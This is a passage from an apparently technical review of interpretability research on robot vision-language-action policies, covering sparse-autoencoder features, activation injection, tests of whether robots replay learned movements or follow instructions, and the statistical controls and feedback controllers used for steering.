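These results are stronger than a change in speed or height because the robot performed one recognisable stage of the task and left out another. The main text describes three tasks per feature, without success rates. Swann and colleagues also found that steering many features with clear activity patterns had little or unpredictable effect.

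The first version of the paper contains no test on a physical robot. According to Grant and colleagues, the later conference version uses SAE features to steer which object a real arm chooses when its instruction is empty. This is an easier test than steering against an instruction, because the steering doesn't have to override a command to pick up something else.

### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues use the robot's movement to choose features. An algorithm picks the fewest moments of a rollout, called keyframes, such that straight lines between the hand's positions at those moments stay close to its real path. A rollout has about four to seven keyframes. Within each task, they group the keyframes into events, as described earlier, and keep the events that occur in at least half of the rollouts.

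They then score each feature by how closely its activation around an event resembles a spike, a step up or a step down. They first subtract the feature's average activation over the time window, so a feature that stays at 5 throughout scores zero, while one that jumps from 0 to 1 as the gripper closes scores well. For comparison, they rank features by average activation and draw some at random.

To test a ranking, they set one feature at a time to zero while the robot runs, and average the results over the top five features for OpenVLA or the top three for π0.5. The edit changes the hidden state $h$ only by the difference that the feature makes:

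$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the SAE's code, $z'$ is the edited code and $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The table gives success rates on LIBERO, with ranges over four layers for π0.5.

| Where | No edit | Event-matched feature removed | Highly active feature removed | Random feature removed |
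|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone | 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5 action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, the event-matched features mattered most. Nearly all of the 19-point drop came from the top three of the five, so removing one of those caused a drop of about 32 points on average. High activation doesn't explain this, since removing the most active features caused a drop of only 4.5 points, and the two rankings shared just 5% of their features. But the last layer is next to the output, so a feature there whose activation jumps when the gripper closes may simply raise the score of the "close" token. Removing it would then hurt performance even if the model didn't represent the event.

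In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any strongly active feature stopped the robot from completing its tasks. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence about events. Single edits to the backbone had little effect.

Features that adjust a movement can be found without event matching. The feature that raised the bowl by 6.1 cm in the earlier example came from the random sample. On another task, a ranked feature raised the bowl by 7.2 cm, and all 20 trials succeeded. Jin and colleagues screened only three ranked and three random features per task, which is too few to give a good estimate of how common such features are.

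### An SAE from a language model, and a swapped goal

Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (2025), avoided training an SAE at all. Magma, the VLA they studied, contains the language model Llama 3, and a public SAE for layer 25 of that model already existed. They inserted this SAE at the same layer of Magma. They then collected pairs of similar scenes in which the gripper should open in one ($x^+$) and close in the other ($x^-$), and averaged the differences between their codes:

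$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z(x_i^+) - z(x_i^-)\big)$$

In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, a multiple of $v$ was added to the code while the robot ran, and the decoded result replaced the original activation. This made the gripper open more often. Feature 4909 dominated the difference. Amplifying it had a large effect on the gripper but also weakly activated many other features, so the edit did not isolate a single feature.

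The result suggests that a dictionary learned from Llama's text can still be useful after robot training, but the experiment has limitations. Because the SAE's output replaces the activation, the steered run also includes the SAE's reconstruction errors. A run with the SAE in place and no steering would separate the effect of those errors from the effect of steering. Khan and colleagues measured how the gripper behaved but not whether the carrot reached the plate, and a gripper that stays open can't carry the carrot. Looking up which text activates feature 4909 would show whether it has a related meaning in Llama.

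*Editing the Goal* (2026) encodes each token of π0.5 separately and changes the features only at the word that names the goal. Swapping in a different task's features at layer 0 made the robot complete that task in all 20 rollouts, although the written instruction stayed the same. The swap worked in at most 4 of 20 rollouts on one group of tasks at layer 5, and it failed at layer 11.

Layer 0 is one block past the input embedding, so an edit there is close to typing a different word. By layer 5, other tokens have probably already copied the goal, so changing the original word has little effect. Removing one feature did little even at layer 0. Of 40 such removals, 39 left the success rate at 80% or more, so no single feature seems to encode the goal.

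With a different SAE design, the Matryoshka SAE, swapping features chosen for the goal word worked about as well as swapping random features on one group of tasks. The random edits were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the change produced by replacing the word itself. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence that the chosen features represent the word, unless random edits of the same size fail.

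### A good reconstruction can still stop the robot

A basic check on an SAE is to replace the hidden state with the SAE's copy, change nothing else and let the robot run. If the robot fails, the dictionary is missing something the policy needs. Grant and colleagues did this for five VLAs, with one SAE trained on separate action tokens and another trained on their average. These are the success rates:

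| Model | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA (about 1 billion parameters) | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The unmodified π0.5 succeeded in 89.9% of runs on average across the four LIBERO suites. Averaging over its 50 action tokens cut the success rate to 3.3%, although the SAE's $R^2$ stayed above 0.95.

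An SAE can reconstruct averaged activations well even when the averaging has destroyed information, because the loss happens before the SAE receives them. The 50 tokens stand for 50 successive steps of a movement. Suppose one hidden activation is +1 for the first 25 tokens, where the hand moves down, and −1 for the last 25, where it lifts. The average is 0. An SAE can reproduce that 0 perfectly, but putting it back into all 50 positions erases the difference between moving down and lifting. Grant and colleagues say that averaging removes the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

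Their results also depend on how the reconstruction goes back into the model. When they added it as a correction to the original activations, the failure with averages disappeared on OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA. The paper is inconsistent here, since its own comparison shows no such failure on GR00T and X-VLA under plain replacement. A correction of the kind Jin and colleagues use also makes the check much weaker. If nobody edits the code $z$, then $z' = z$ and $h' = h$, so the robot behaves normally however bad the SAE is.

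The base version of OpenVLA did worse. In Grant and colleagues' tests, inserting an SAE cut its success to 0% at every layer except the last. Jin and colleagues found nearly the same pattern, with success rates of 0% at layers 0 and 16, 0.2% at layer 24 and 34.8% at the last layer.

Both groups blame OpenVLA's discrete action tokens, because a small error can make the model choose a different token. A LIBERO episode lasts about 160 steps, and the model chooses seven tokens per step, or about 1,130 per episode. If the SAE changed just 1% of them, the robot would make 11 wrong choices, each of which would alter the images that follow. Results from OpenVLA-OFT support this account. It shares OpenVLA's architecture but outputs continuous numbers, and it kept 80% success with an SAE on each token. However, OpenVLA-OFT also predicts a whole chunk of actions at once, so its errors have fewer chances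 to build up.

A higher reconstruction score does not always mean that the robot performs better with the SAE. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the SAE at OpenVLA's last layer captured slightly less of the variance (99.5%) than the one at layer 16, but the robot succeeded in a fair share of runs only with the last-layer SAE. At layer 17 of π0.5's expert, the SAE captured only 95.9% of the variance, yet the robot succeeded in 97.2% of runs. This fits the earlier point that an action can depend on directions with little variance.

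Grant and colleagues also tried training SAEs to give similar codes to neighbouring time steps. The similarity between neighbouring codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997 (where 1 is identical), and $R^2$ stayed at 0.97 or above on three models, but success fell on every model they tested. With codes that similar, the moment before a grasp is encoded almost the same way as the grasp itself.

### How far to trust a feature's name

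Researchers can name a language model's features by reading the passages that activate them, but for robot models they watch video. Swann and colleagues look at a feature's activity in one episode, then check the ten episodes in which it peaks highest. They state on their project page that there is no theoretical guarantee that a feature corresponds to one human concept. They trained several SAEs from different random starting points and found that the strongest features reappeared each time. This shows that the features reflect patterns in π0.5's activations, but a feature that reappears can still have the wrong name.

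Jin and colleagues ask a vision-language model to describe each cluster of keyframes, for instance as an approach or a release. They use these descriptions mainly for display, because describing an event does not establish what the features that respond to it mean.

Grant and colleagues name features automatically from the tasks. For a concept such as "basket", they compare a feature's activity in tasks that contain the concept with its activity in tasks that don't. Its score is

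$$\text{score}_f = d_f \times \text{freq}_f$$

where $d_f$ is the difference in average activity divided by its spread, and $\text{freq}_f$ is how often the feature is among the active ones. They trained more than 520 SAEs and found features for 79 concepts. Readers can browse them in Action Atlas, an online tool with more than 10,000 videos of rollouts.

This scoring can't always distinguish a concept from its surroundings. The ten tasks of the LIBERO-Object suite share one base scene. If the basket appears only in that scene, a feature that responds to the colour of the table would score as highly for "basket" as one that responds to the basket.

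Removing a feature helps to check its name only if removals have specific effects. In Grant and colleagues' tests, removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. They take this as a sign that several features share each concept, but some of the names could also be wrong. By contrast, in most layers of the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of removals cut success by 50 percentage points or more. When so many different removals cause failure, a failure is little evidence that any particular feature is named correctly.

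When a benchmark is narrow, more descriptions fit the same feature. Swann and colleagues describe F1902 as transport towards the goal. It is active in more than 99% of LIBERO episodes, but LIBERO has only about 20 visual environments, so the feature may be less general than that figure suggests. If the goal is usually in the same place in a given scene, a feature for "move to that spot on the table" would show the same activity and have the same effect when steered. Moving the basket 20 cm and steering F1902 again would distinguish the two descriptions. If the arm goes to the basket, the feature tracks the goal, but if it goes to the basket's old position, the feature should be named for a location.

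## Does the robot follow the instruction or replay a learned movement?

Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of their runs on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tasks used in much of the work described so far. But the test repeats the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and goals and only slightly different starting positions, so a model could score well by learning one movement for each scene and ignoring the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered the tasks to see whether VLAs do this.

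### Moving the objects and changing the words

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 episodes per task. They recoloured or resized objects, moved them, reworded the instruction, changed the background, or asked for a different task built from familiar parts. Success fell almost to zero when they moved the objects or changed the task, though π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs with moved objects on LIBERO-Goal, one of the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded there. Grant and colleagues report that moving the objects cut π0.5's success from 92–98% to 8–38% across all four suites, and they cite LIBERO-Plus for the same weakness.

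OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. If a unit is a metre, as is usual in such simulators, 0.2 is 20 centimetres, a long way on a tabletop. The hand moved towards the object's old position, which is better evidence of replay than the failures alone. A model could also fail at that distance because it locates objects badly outside the region it trained on.

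Zhou and colleagues also describe single episodes. When they told the robot to put the salad dressing in the basket but replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. These tests have no correct answer, though. A VLA outputs a movement for every input, and one trained only on successful demonstrations has never seen an example of refusing.

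Zhou and colleagues write that the models' outputs stay the same when the instruction is nonsense, but also that the models are severely sensitive to small changes of wording. Both could be true of different models or tasks, but the two claims support different explanations.

Averages over LIBERO-PRO can also mislead. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), for example, averages results over changes to the object, position, wording and task. A policy that replayed a fixed movement would pass the object and wording tests, because the correct movement stays the same. If it scored 90% on those two and zero on the others, its average would be 45%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding of the instruction.

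### Writing one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models using activation injection, in which they recorded activations during task A and wrote them into runs of task B. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers.

To decide whose path the arm followed, they compared its commands $a^{\text{inj}}$ with those from an ordinary run of each task:

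$$\Delta = \cos(a^{\text{inj}}, a^{A}) - \cos(a^{\text{inj}}, a^{B})$$

The cosine is 1 when two sequences of commands point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The override rate is the share of episodes that followed A, among those with a clear winner:

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{N(\Delta > 0.05)}{N(\Delta > 0.05) + N(\Delta < -0.05)}$$

The rate excludes episodes in the tie band, where $\Delta$ is between −0.05 and 0.05. If A and B both start with a reach to the right, an injected run might have cosines of 0.97 and 0.95, which are too close to show which task it followed. But an arm that moved incoherently, with both cosines near zero, would also count as a tie and be excluded. Grant and colleagues therefore also report the share of all episodes with $\Delta > 0$.

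| Model | Episodes | Override rate | Share with Δ > 0, ties included | Task B succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

The result for π0.5 doesn't depend on how ties are treated, but X-VLA's does. For X-VLA and GR00T, the figures that include ties compare the hand's velocity instead of the commands, and cover fewer episodes. X-VLA's figure is even lower, at 39.5%, when measured on the commands. Grant and colleagues warn against comparing models across the two measures.

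SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, one injecting into its action expert (78.6%) and the other into its vision-language part (25.6%). The arm reached for the wrong place after expert injections and tended to stall after vision-language injections. GR00T's rate fell as tasks got longer, from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on the long tasks.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, after which it succeeded in 160 of 210 runs. They then swapped activations between two tasks, stacking a grey block on a blue one and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With the stacking activations injected, the robot stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction named the toy. With the toy activations injected under the stacking instruction, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other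 eight, it also reached for the toy first and went elsewhere only after the grasp failed. Without injection, the robot never did the other task (0 of 24 and 0 of 25 runs).

Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 injected runs, the hand went to the recorded position and closed on nothing. They conclude that fine-tuned VLAs store movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

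### Would any policy replay under these conditions?

The injection alone doesn't support the conclusion, because a policy that tracks objects perfectly would behave the same way. In the earlier example, the hand moves by a tenth of its command, with $u = -2(x - g)$. If the cup is at $g = 1$ and the hand starts at 0, the commands are 2, 1.6, 1.28 and so on, and together they move the hand by 1. If we record these commands, move the cup to 1.5 and play them back, the hand stops at 1 and misses the cup. Without the playback, the same policy would have reached 1.5. The playback removed the policy's access to the cup's position, so the miss isn't evidence of how the policy normally finds cups.

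The injection into π0.5 is a playback of this kind. Nothing comes after the last layer of the expert except the conversion into a velocity, so overwriting that layer fixes the velocity at every denoising step, whatever the camera sees. If $v_k$ is the recorded velocity at step $k$, the original run produced

$$a_A = \epsilon_A + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k$$

from its starting noise $\epsilon_A$. The injected run starts from different noise $\epsilon_B$ and adds the same velocities, so it produces

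$$\epsilon_B + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

Grant and colleagues derive this result themselves. When they reused the recorded starting noise, as they did on the UR10e, the output matched task A's action exactly. The simulated runs used fresh noise, which changed the action by 2.18 and 3.73 in two draws, although the action itself had a size of only 1.03. The simulated robots were therefore following a noisy copy of the recorded commands. The direction of movement survived because the noise differs from one chunk to the next and partly averages out over an episode.

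In a model with one stream of activations, such as OpenVLA-OFT, overwriting every token has the same effect at any layer, because later layers compute only from those activations. SmolVLA's design forced Grant and colleagues to overwrite only each layer's feed-forward output, leaving the rest of the stream intact. Its lower override rate may therefore reflect a weaker intervention rather than a different way of storing movements.

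### Which controls answer the objection?

Grant and colleagues ran several controls on π0.5, but most of them address other doubts.

One control replaced the recorded activations with random vectors of the same length. In simulation, the arm's path was closer to A's than to B's in 50% of 50 episodes and then 45.5% of 200, about what chance would give. On the UR10e, random vectors produced the other task in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 runs. So the content of the recording matters, and the robot doesn't fall back on a familiar movement whenever something disturbs it. This control can't show whether a recording would force a replay in any policy, because a random vector is not a recorded movement. It also shows that chance is near 50% when every episode is counted, which makes GR00T's 57.0% hard to interpret without the same control on that model.

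Another control varied the number of fine-tuning demonstrations (168, 512 or 1,693), and the arm followed A in 54 of 54 episodes. Grant and colleagues infer that a shortage of data doesn't cause the effect. But a forced replay would also give 54 out of 54 whatever the training, so this result can't distinguish the two accounts.

Shuffling the recorded steps lowered the share to between 70% and 83% on the same three models. If the injection started a stored movement, shuffling should have lowered the share further. The commands are displacements of the hand, which add up to the same total in any order, so the arm would still drift towards A's part of the table.

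The most informative control blended a share $\alpha$ of the recorded activation with a share $1 - \alpha$ of the live one. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the arm followed A in 4 of 35 episodes and still completed B in 19. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it followed A in 34 of 35 and completed B in 3. The camera could still influence the arm in these blends. In the cup example, if half of each command were recorded and half live, the recorded half would fade as the original movement ended, and the live half would then bring the hand to the cup. π0.5 rarely recovered like this, which supports Grant and colleagues' view that the policy corrects itself poorly, although by then the camera may have shown it a scene unlike any in training. The test used seven pairs of tasks on one suite.

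Evidence from runs without any injection is mixed. On the UR10e, the uninjected policy still reached the object after the object had moved 10 to 15 cm, so the policy followed the object in normal operation. Grant and colleagues accept that the locking to coordinates is a property of the injected movement. In simulation, however, π0.5 failed all 25 runs of one long task on one block of consecutive random seeds, which set the objects' starting positions. It succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 runs on the neighbouring blocks. X-VLA and SmolVLA also scored 0 of 25 on that block, but OpenVLA-OFT scored 23. These failures, together with LIBERO-PRO's position tests, are better evidence for coordinate-bound movement than the override rate, because the models were running normally.

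The cause of the position failures is also disputed. *Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuned π0.5 failed on hardware when objects moved. Grant and colleagues report that the paper attributes this to drift in the visual encoder, but they place the fault later, in the action pathway, because their probes could still decode the scene with over 99% accuracy. That result doesn't settle the cause, since a probe can succeed even when the encoder has changed in ways that cause errors in the action expert.

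### When the words matter

Grant and colleagues tested whether the models use their instructions by replacing the instructions with an empty string. The table gives success with the correct instruction, then with the empty string.

| Model | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 91% → 55% | 93% → 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% |
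| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | not tested | 97% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | not tested | not tested |

How much a policy needs language depends partly on the task. The ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. A policy that always performed the same task would score 10%, close to what OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA achieved without an instruction. In LIBERO-Object, the objects on the table often reveal the task, and most models kept much of their success without an instruction.

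The answer also depends on the model. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT barely needed the instruction, while SmolVLA failed all 500 runs without one. But an empty string is unusual input, so failing on it doesn't show that a model understood the words it replaced. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the ordinary instruction. It apparently needed the words for the task but did not act on the "not", which would rarely appear in robot demonstrations.

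In every model that takes instructions, a linear probe on late layers classified prompts by category with over 99% accuracy. This is unsurprising, since an empty string, a negation and a normal command differ plainly at the input. The instruction can be read from all of these models, but they use it only in some tasks.

These findings replace a stronger claim. Grant and colleagues first reported about 25,000 rollouts on three models and concluded that "vision completely dominates language", with empty prompts doing as well as correct ones. A later version covered six models and over 394,000 rollouts, and still reported that π0.5 succeeded 77.0% of the time on LIBERO-Object and 80.0% on LIBERO-Goal without an instruction. In the latest version, with over 420,000 rollouts, those figures are 31.6% and 5.8%. The baselines rose (from 77.4% to 91.0% on LIBERO-Object), so the test conditions must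 have changed too. The statistics behind the earlier claim were also inconsistent. Grant and colleagues gave $F(4, 3391) = 1.23$ with an effect size of 0.012, but that value of $F$ implies an effect size of about 0.0014.

The original argument also relied on an injection experiment. When π0.5 was given an empty instruction, writing recorded activations into its vision-language backbone made its actions almost identical to normal ones (a cosine of 0.999). Grant and colleagues took this as evidence that vision dominates, but the recordings came from runs with the correct instruction, so they carried the instruction as well as the image. The result shows that the action expert gets what it needs from the backbone, but not whether that information comes from vision or language.

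### Putting the goal back without the instruction

A more selective edit gives better evidence that the models use language. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and edited only the activations at those word positions. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 did the chosen task in 139 of 150 runs with the true instruction and 12 with filler. Adding a single direction at layer 2 of the backbone raised the filler count to 113 successes. A random direction of the same size gave 6, and a direction from another task gave 2.

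This edit doesn't force the robot to replay a learned movement, because the later layers still receive the camera image and compute the movement themselves. In a pilot, the edit failed at layers 9 and 13, which fits the evidence from *Editing the Goal* that π0.5 reads the goal word early. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though the form of the edit varied. On OpenVLA-OFT, the edit succeeded in 8 of 30 runs, compared with 6 with filler alone.

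The edit restored a goal that the robot already carried out in that scene, and Grant and colleagues did not test the edit against a competing instruction. Moving the bowl before restoring the goal "bowl" would show whether the direction represents an object or a place. Moving the basket would test the same thing for the SAE feature F1902.

Zhou and colleagues' model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both. Li (2026), in *VLAs are confined yet capable of generalizing to novel tasks*, mixed the text activations of two trained tasks inside π0 to obtain a task that combines them. If mixing activations fixes a failure like this, the model already had both movements and the written instruction did not trigger them in order. That would not show that the model understands the combined task, because replaying two memorised movements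 in sequence could also complete it.

### Beyond fine-tuned benchmark models

Grant and colleagues compared models only in simulation, and the UR10e test used one model, fine-tuned on a few hundred demonstrations, on one pair of tasks. Varying the number of demonstrations of the same ten tasks doesn't test their prediction that override should weaken as training data becomes more diverse. They also did not shift the whole scene together, which would show whether the movements are tied to the room or to the arrangement of objects on the table.

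Robots that navigate buildings are a useful contrast, because a building offers many routes and the view alone rarely determines which one to take. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* tests four navigation models, CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA, in simulated buildings absent from their training, where a memorised route would be little use. On the standard benchmark, NaVILA reaches the goal in about 54% of runs and the other three each do so in about 65%.

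The researchers blurred parts of the images, deleted words or replaced them with their opposites, and measured how far the planned path moved:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\big[\mathrm{MSE}(a_j, \tilde a_j) + \lambda\,\angle(\phi_j, \tilde\phi_j)\big]$$

Here $a_j$ and $\tilde a_j$ are the robot's positions after $j+1$ actions with the original and the altered input, $\phi_j$ and $\tilde\phi_j$ are its headings, $h$ is the number of actions in the plan, and $\lambda$ weighs turning against moving. The paths depended on the current view, the instruction and the remembered images, and no single input accounted for the models' decisions. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that words matter when the scene doesn't determine the goal. A changed path shows that the deleted word affected the plan, but not that the model understood the word.

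To check whether the models relied on the right parts of the image, the researchers marked the regions a person would use at 200 decision points. Of the most influential 1% of pixels, 66% lay inside the marked regions for CorrectNav and 48% for NaVILA. The researchers conclude that the models are about as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. That conclusion depends on how much of the image the marked regions covered, because randomly chosen pixels would fall inside them at that rate. For CorrectNav, 36% of the most influential half of the pixels lay inside them. If the share was no higher in the less influential half, the marked regions covered between 18% and 36% of the image, and 66% is roughly two to four times what random pixels would give.

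The models also differed in how much they relied on past images. Blurring remembered images, starting from the oldest, affected CorrectNav and DualVLN more as the route went on, while AwareVLN and NaVILA depended mostly on recent views. The researchers suggest that AwareVLN's written reasoning, which restates its progress, may compensate for the blurred images. They moved each model along the correct route instead of letting it steer, so these tests measure changes in the next few planned actions, not whether the robot would have got lost.

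## How can an intervention be tested and controlled while the robot is moving?

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* blurred navigation models' remembered images while moving the models along the correct route, and also blurred a growing share of the images while the models steered themselves. The two tests gave conflicting results. On the fixed route, blurring changed CorrectNav's planned actions substantially, but when CorrectNav steered with 90% of its memory blurred, it still reached the goal in 35.8% of runs, compared with 56.0% without blurring. AwareVLN's plans changed less on the fixed route, but its success when steering fell from 58.2% to 15.7%. The researchers scaled the fixed-route scores separately for each model, so the comparison between models is rough, but it suggests that an intervention needs both kinds of test.

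### Hold the scene still, then let the robot run

The first stage uses recorded observations. The experimenter runs the network on each one with and without the edit and subtracts:

$$\Delta a_t = \pi_{\text{edit}}(o_t, h_t) - \pi(o_t, h_t)$$

The runs with and without the edit get the same observation, memory and, in a flow-matching model, starting noise, so any difference in the action comes from the edit. This stage takes little compute, because a thousand observations need only two thousand predictions. It shows when during a task the edit has an effect, and whether the effect matches the concept's name. For example, a push towards "up" should raise the vertical part of the command and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

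Testing an intervention on recorded observations can't show whether its effect lasts once the policy can correct for it, and the recordings leave out situations the robot would reach only with the intervention.

In the second stage, the robot runs with and without the edit from the same starting positions and random seeds. The experimenter measures the named quantity, such as the height of the hand, along with the path and the success rate. If the robot moves 20% faster along the same curve in one run, it will be in a different place at step 50, so it helps to compare paths by distance travelled as well as by time. Failed runs should stay in the averages. Jin and colleagues included them when they measured how high the edited arm lifted the bowl. Keeping only the successes would have dropped the runs in which the edit did the most harm.

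The second stage shows how the edit affects the robot, but it mixes the edit's direct effect with the policy's reaction to unfamiliar views. Feeding the edited run's observations to the unedited network, as in the earlier comparison of two policies, helps separate the two effects.

### Five controls

Even a clear change in both stages may have little to do with the named concept. Each control below addresses a different alternative explanation.

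| Control | What it helps to rule out | Studies that included a version of it |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance this strong would have the same effect | Häon and colleagues; Grant and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* |
| Reworded instruction | Words alone would have done as well | Häon and colleagues; Buurmeijer and colleagues |
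| Unrelated concept or task | The edit changes behaviour in general | Grant and colleagues; Jin and colleagues |
| Dose-response curve | The effect is an accident of one strength | Häon and colleagues; Buurmeijer and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; Babu and colleagues; *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* |
| Activations within their usual range | The network is reacting to a state it never produces by itself | Rarely reported; Babu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues limited the strength of some edits instead |

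A dose-response curve is convincing when the effect grows gradually with the intervention's strength and the robot keeps working. Pushing AwareVLN towards written reasoning at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 made it write out its reasoning in 20%, 55%, 90% and 100% of cases.

Measuring unrelated behaviour can show that an edit's effect is narrower or broader than its name suggests. The same researchers clamped neurons in DualVLN to favour "forward" over "turn". Forward actions rose by 3.2% and left turns fell by 19.3%, but right turns fell by only 0.8%. An edit that suppresses turning in general should reduce both kinds of turn. The test covered only five episodes, so the difference may come from the routes rather than the edit.

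Equal size is harder to define than it seems. Let two activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The pushes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same length. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures a displacement $\delta$ relative to the usual spread $\Sigma$, is

$$D = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$$

$D$ is 1.0 for the first push and 4.5 for the second. The second push takes the network far outside its usual states, although each activation has moved by only one standard deviation. A random direction may therefore disturb the robot more than the concept direction just because it takes the network further from those states, or it may have no effect because later layers don't respond to it. Random pushes that match the concept push in both $D$ and length give a fairer comparison.

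### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an edited robot succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, 8 in 10 gives about 49% to 94%. For 80 in 100, the range is 71% to 87%. Ten runs therefore can't distinguish a policy that fails half the time from one that almost never fails. (The simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives an upper limit of 105% for 8 in 10.)

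Paired seeds, which start the edited and unedited policies from the same states, give more information from the same number of runs. Suppose the unedited policy succeeds in 30 of 50 runs and the edited one in 37. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval for the improvement is −4 to +32 percentage points, which includes no effect. If the runs are paired, the experimenter can also count the states where the outcome changed. Suppose the edit turned 8 failures into successes and 1 success into a failure. A split at least that uneven would occur only 4% of the time if the edit had no effect. If the counts were 15 and 8 instead, the success totals would be the same, but the probability would be 21%. Pairing helps most when the starting state largely determines the outcome.

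Detecting a rise in success rate from 70% to 80% takes about 290 independent runs of each policy, for the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. At two minutes per run, including resetting the table, testing both policies takes more than 19 hours on a physical robot. Real-robot studies usually use far fewer runs. Miao and colleagues, for example, ran 15 trials per task on their arm. Measuring a continuous quantity such as height gives more information per run than recording success or failure, which is one reason the ten runs per condition in Häon and colleagues' height test could be informative.

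### A push that changes during the run

Steering with a constant push works poorly because the right amount of steering varies during a task. A push that holds the hand 5 cm too high helps it clear obstacles on the way, but then the gripper closes above a 3 cm tall block. The push also continues after the robot has reached the desired height or speed.

Babu and colleagues replace the constant with a feedback controller, CTRL-STEER. They select neurons in OpenVLA by their closeness to six words (up, down, left, right, forward and backward), inspect the candidates by hand and keep ten. At each step, a controller sets these neurons' activations to a new value $\alpha_t$. In the simpler version it computes the error $e_t = c^* - c_t$ between the target and the measured height or speed, and applies a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula:

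$$\alpha_t = 4.0\,e_t + 0.5\sum_{i \le t} e_i + 1.0\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The value stays between 0 and 20. The targets are twice the hand's starting height and a speed of 30 cm a second, both higher than the unsteered robot ever reached.

This controller sends the same number to all ten neurons, which came from words with opposite meanings, so raising it may push "up" and "down" together. The size of the push is also unclear because it depends on the units of the errors. At the robot's average speed of about 14 cm a second, the first term alone is 64 if errors are in cm a second, which would keep the controller at its limit of 20 most of the time, but only 0.64 if they are in metres a second.

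The second version is a small policy trained by reinforcement learning, which sets each neuron separately. Its state is

$$s_t = \big[m_t,\ m_t - m_{t-1},\ \alpha_{t-1},\ t/T\big]$$

where $m_t$ holds the ten neurons' activations, $\alpha_{t-1}$ is the previous setting and $t/T$ is the elapsed fraction of the run. The policy never receives the measured height or speed, which enter only through the training reward:

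$$r_t = r_{\text{steer}}(t) + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}$$

The first term is the current height or speed, and the second rewards completing the task. Babu and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 100 to 1,000 for height. If $\lambda$ is too small, the robot earns more by hovering than by completing the task. Suppose the hand averages 1.06 metres, as in the LIBERO-Goal suite, and success ends the run after 160 steps. Without discounting of later rewards, success earns $170 + \lambda$ and hovering for all 900 permitted steps earns 954, so $\lambda$ must be above about 784 for success to earn more.

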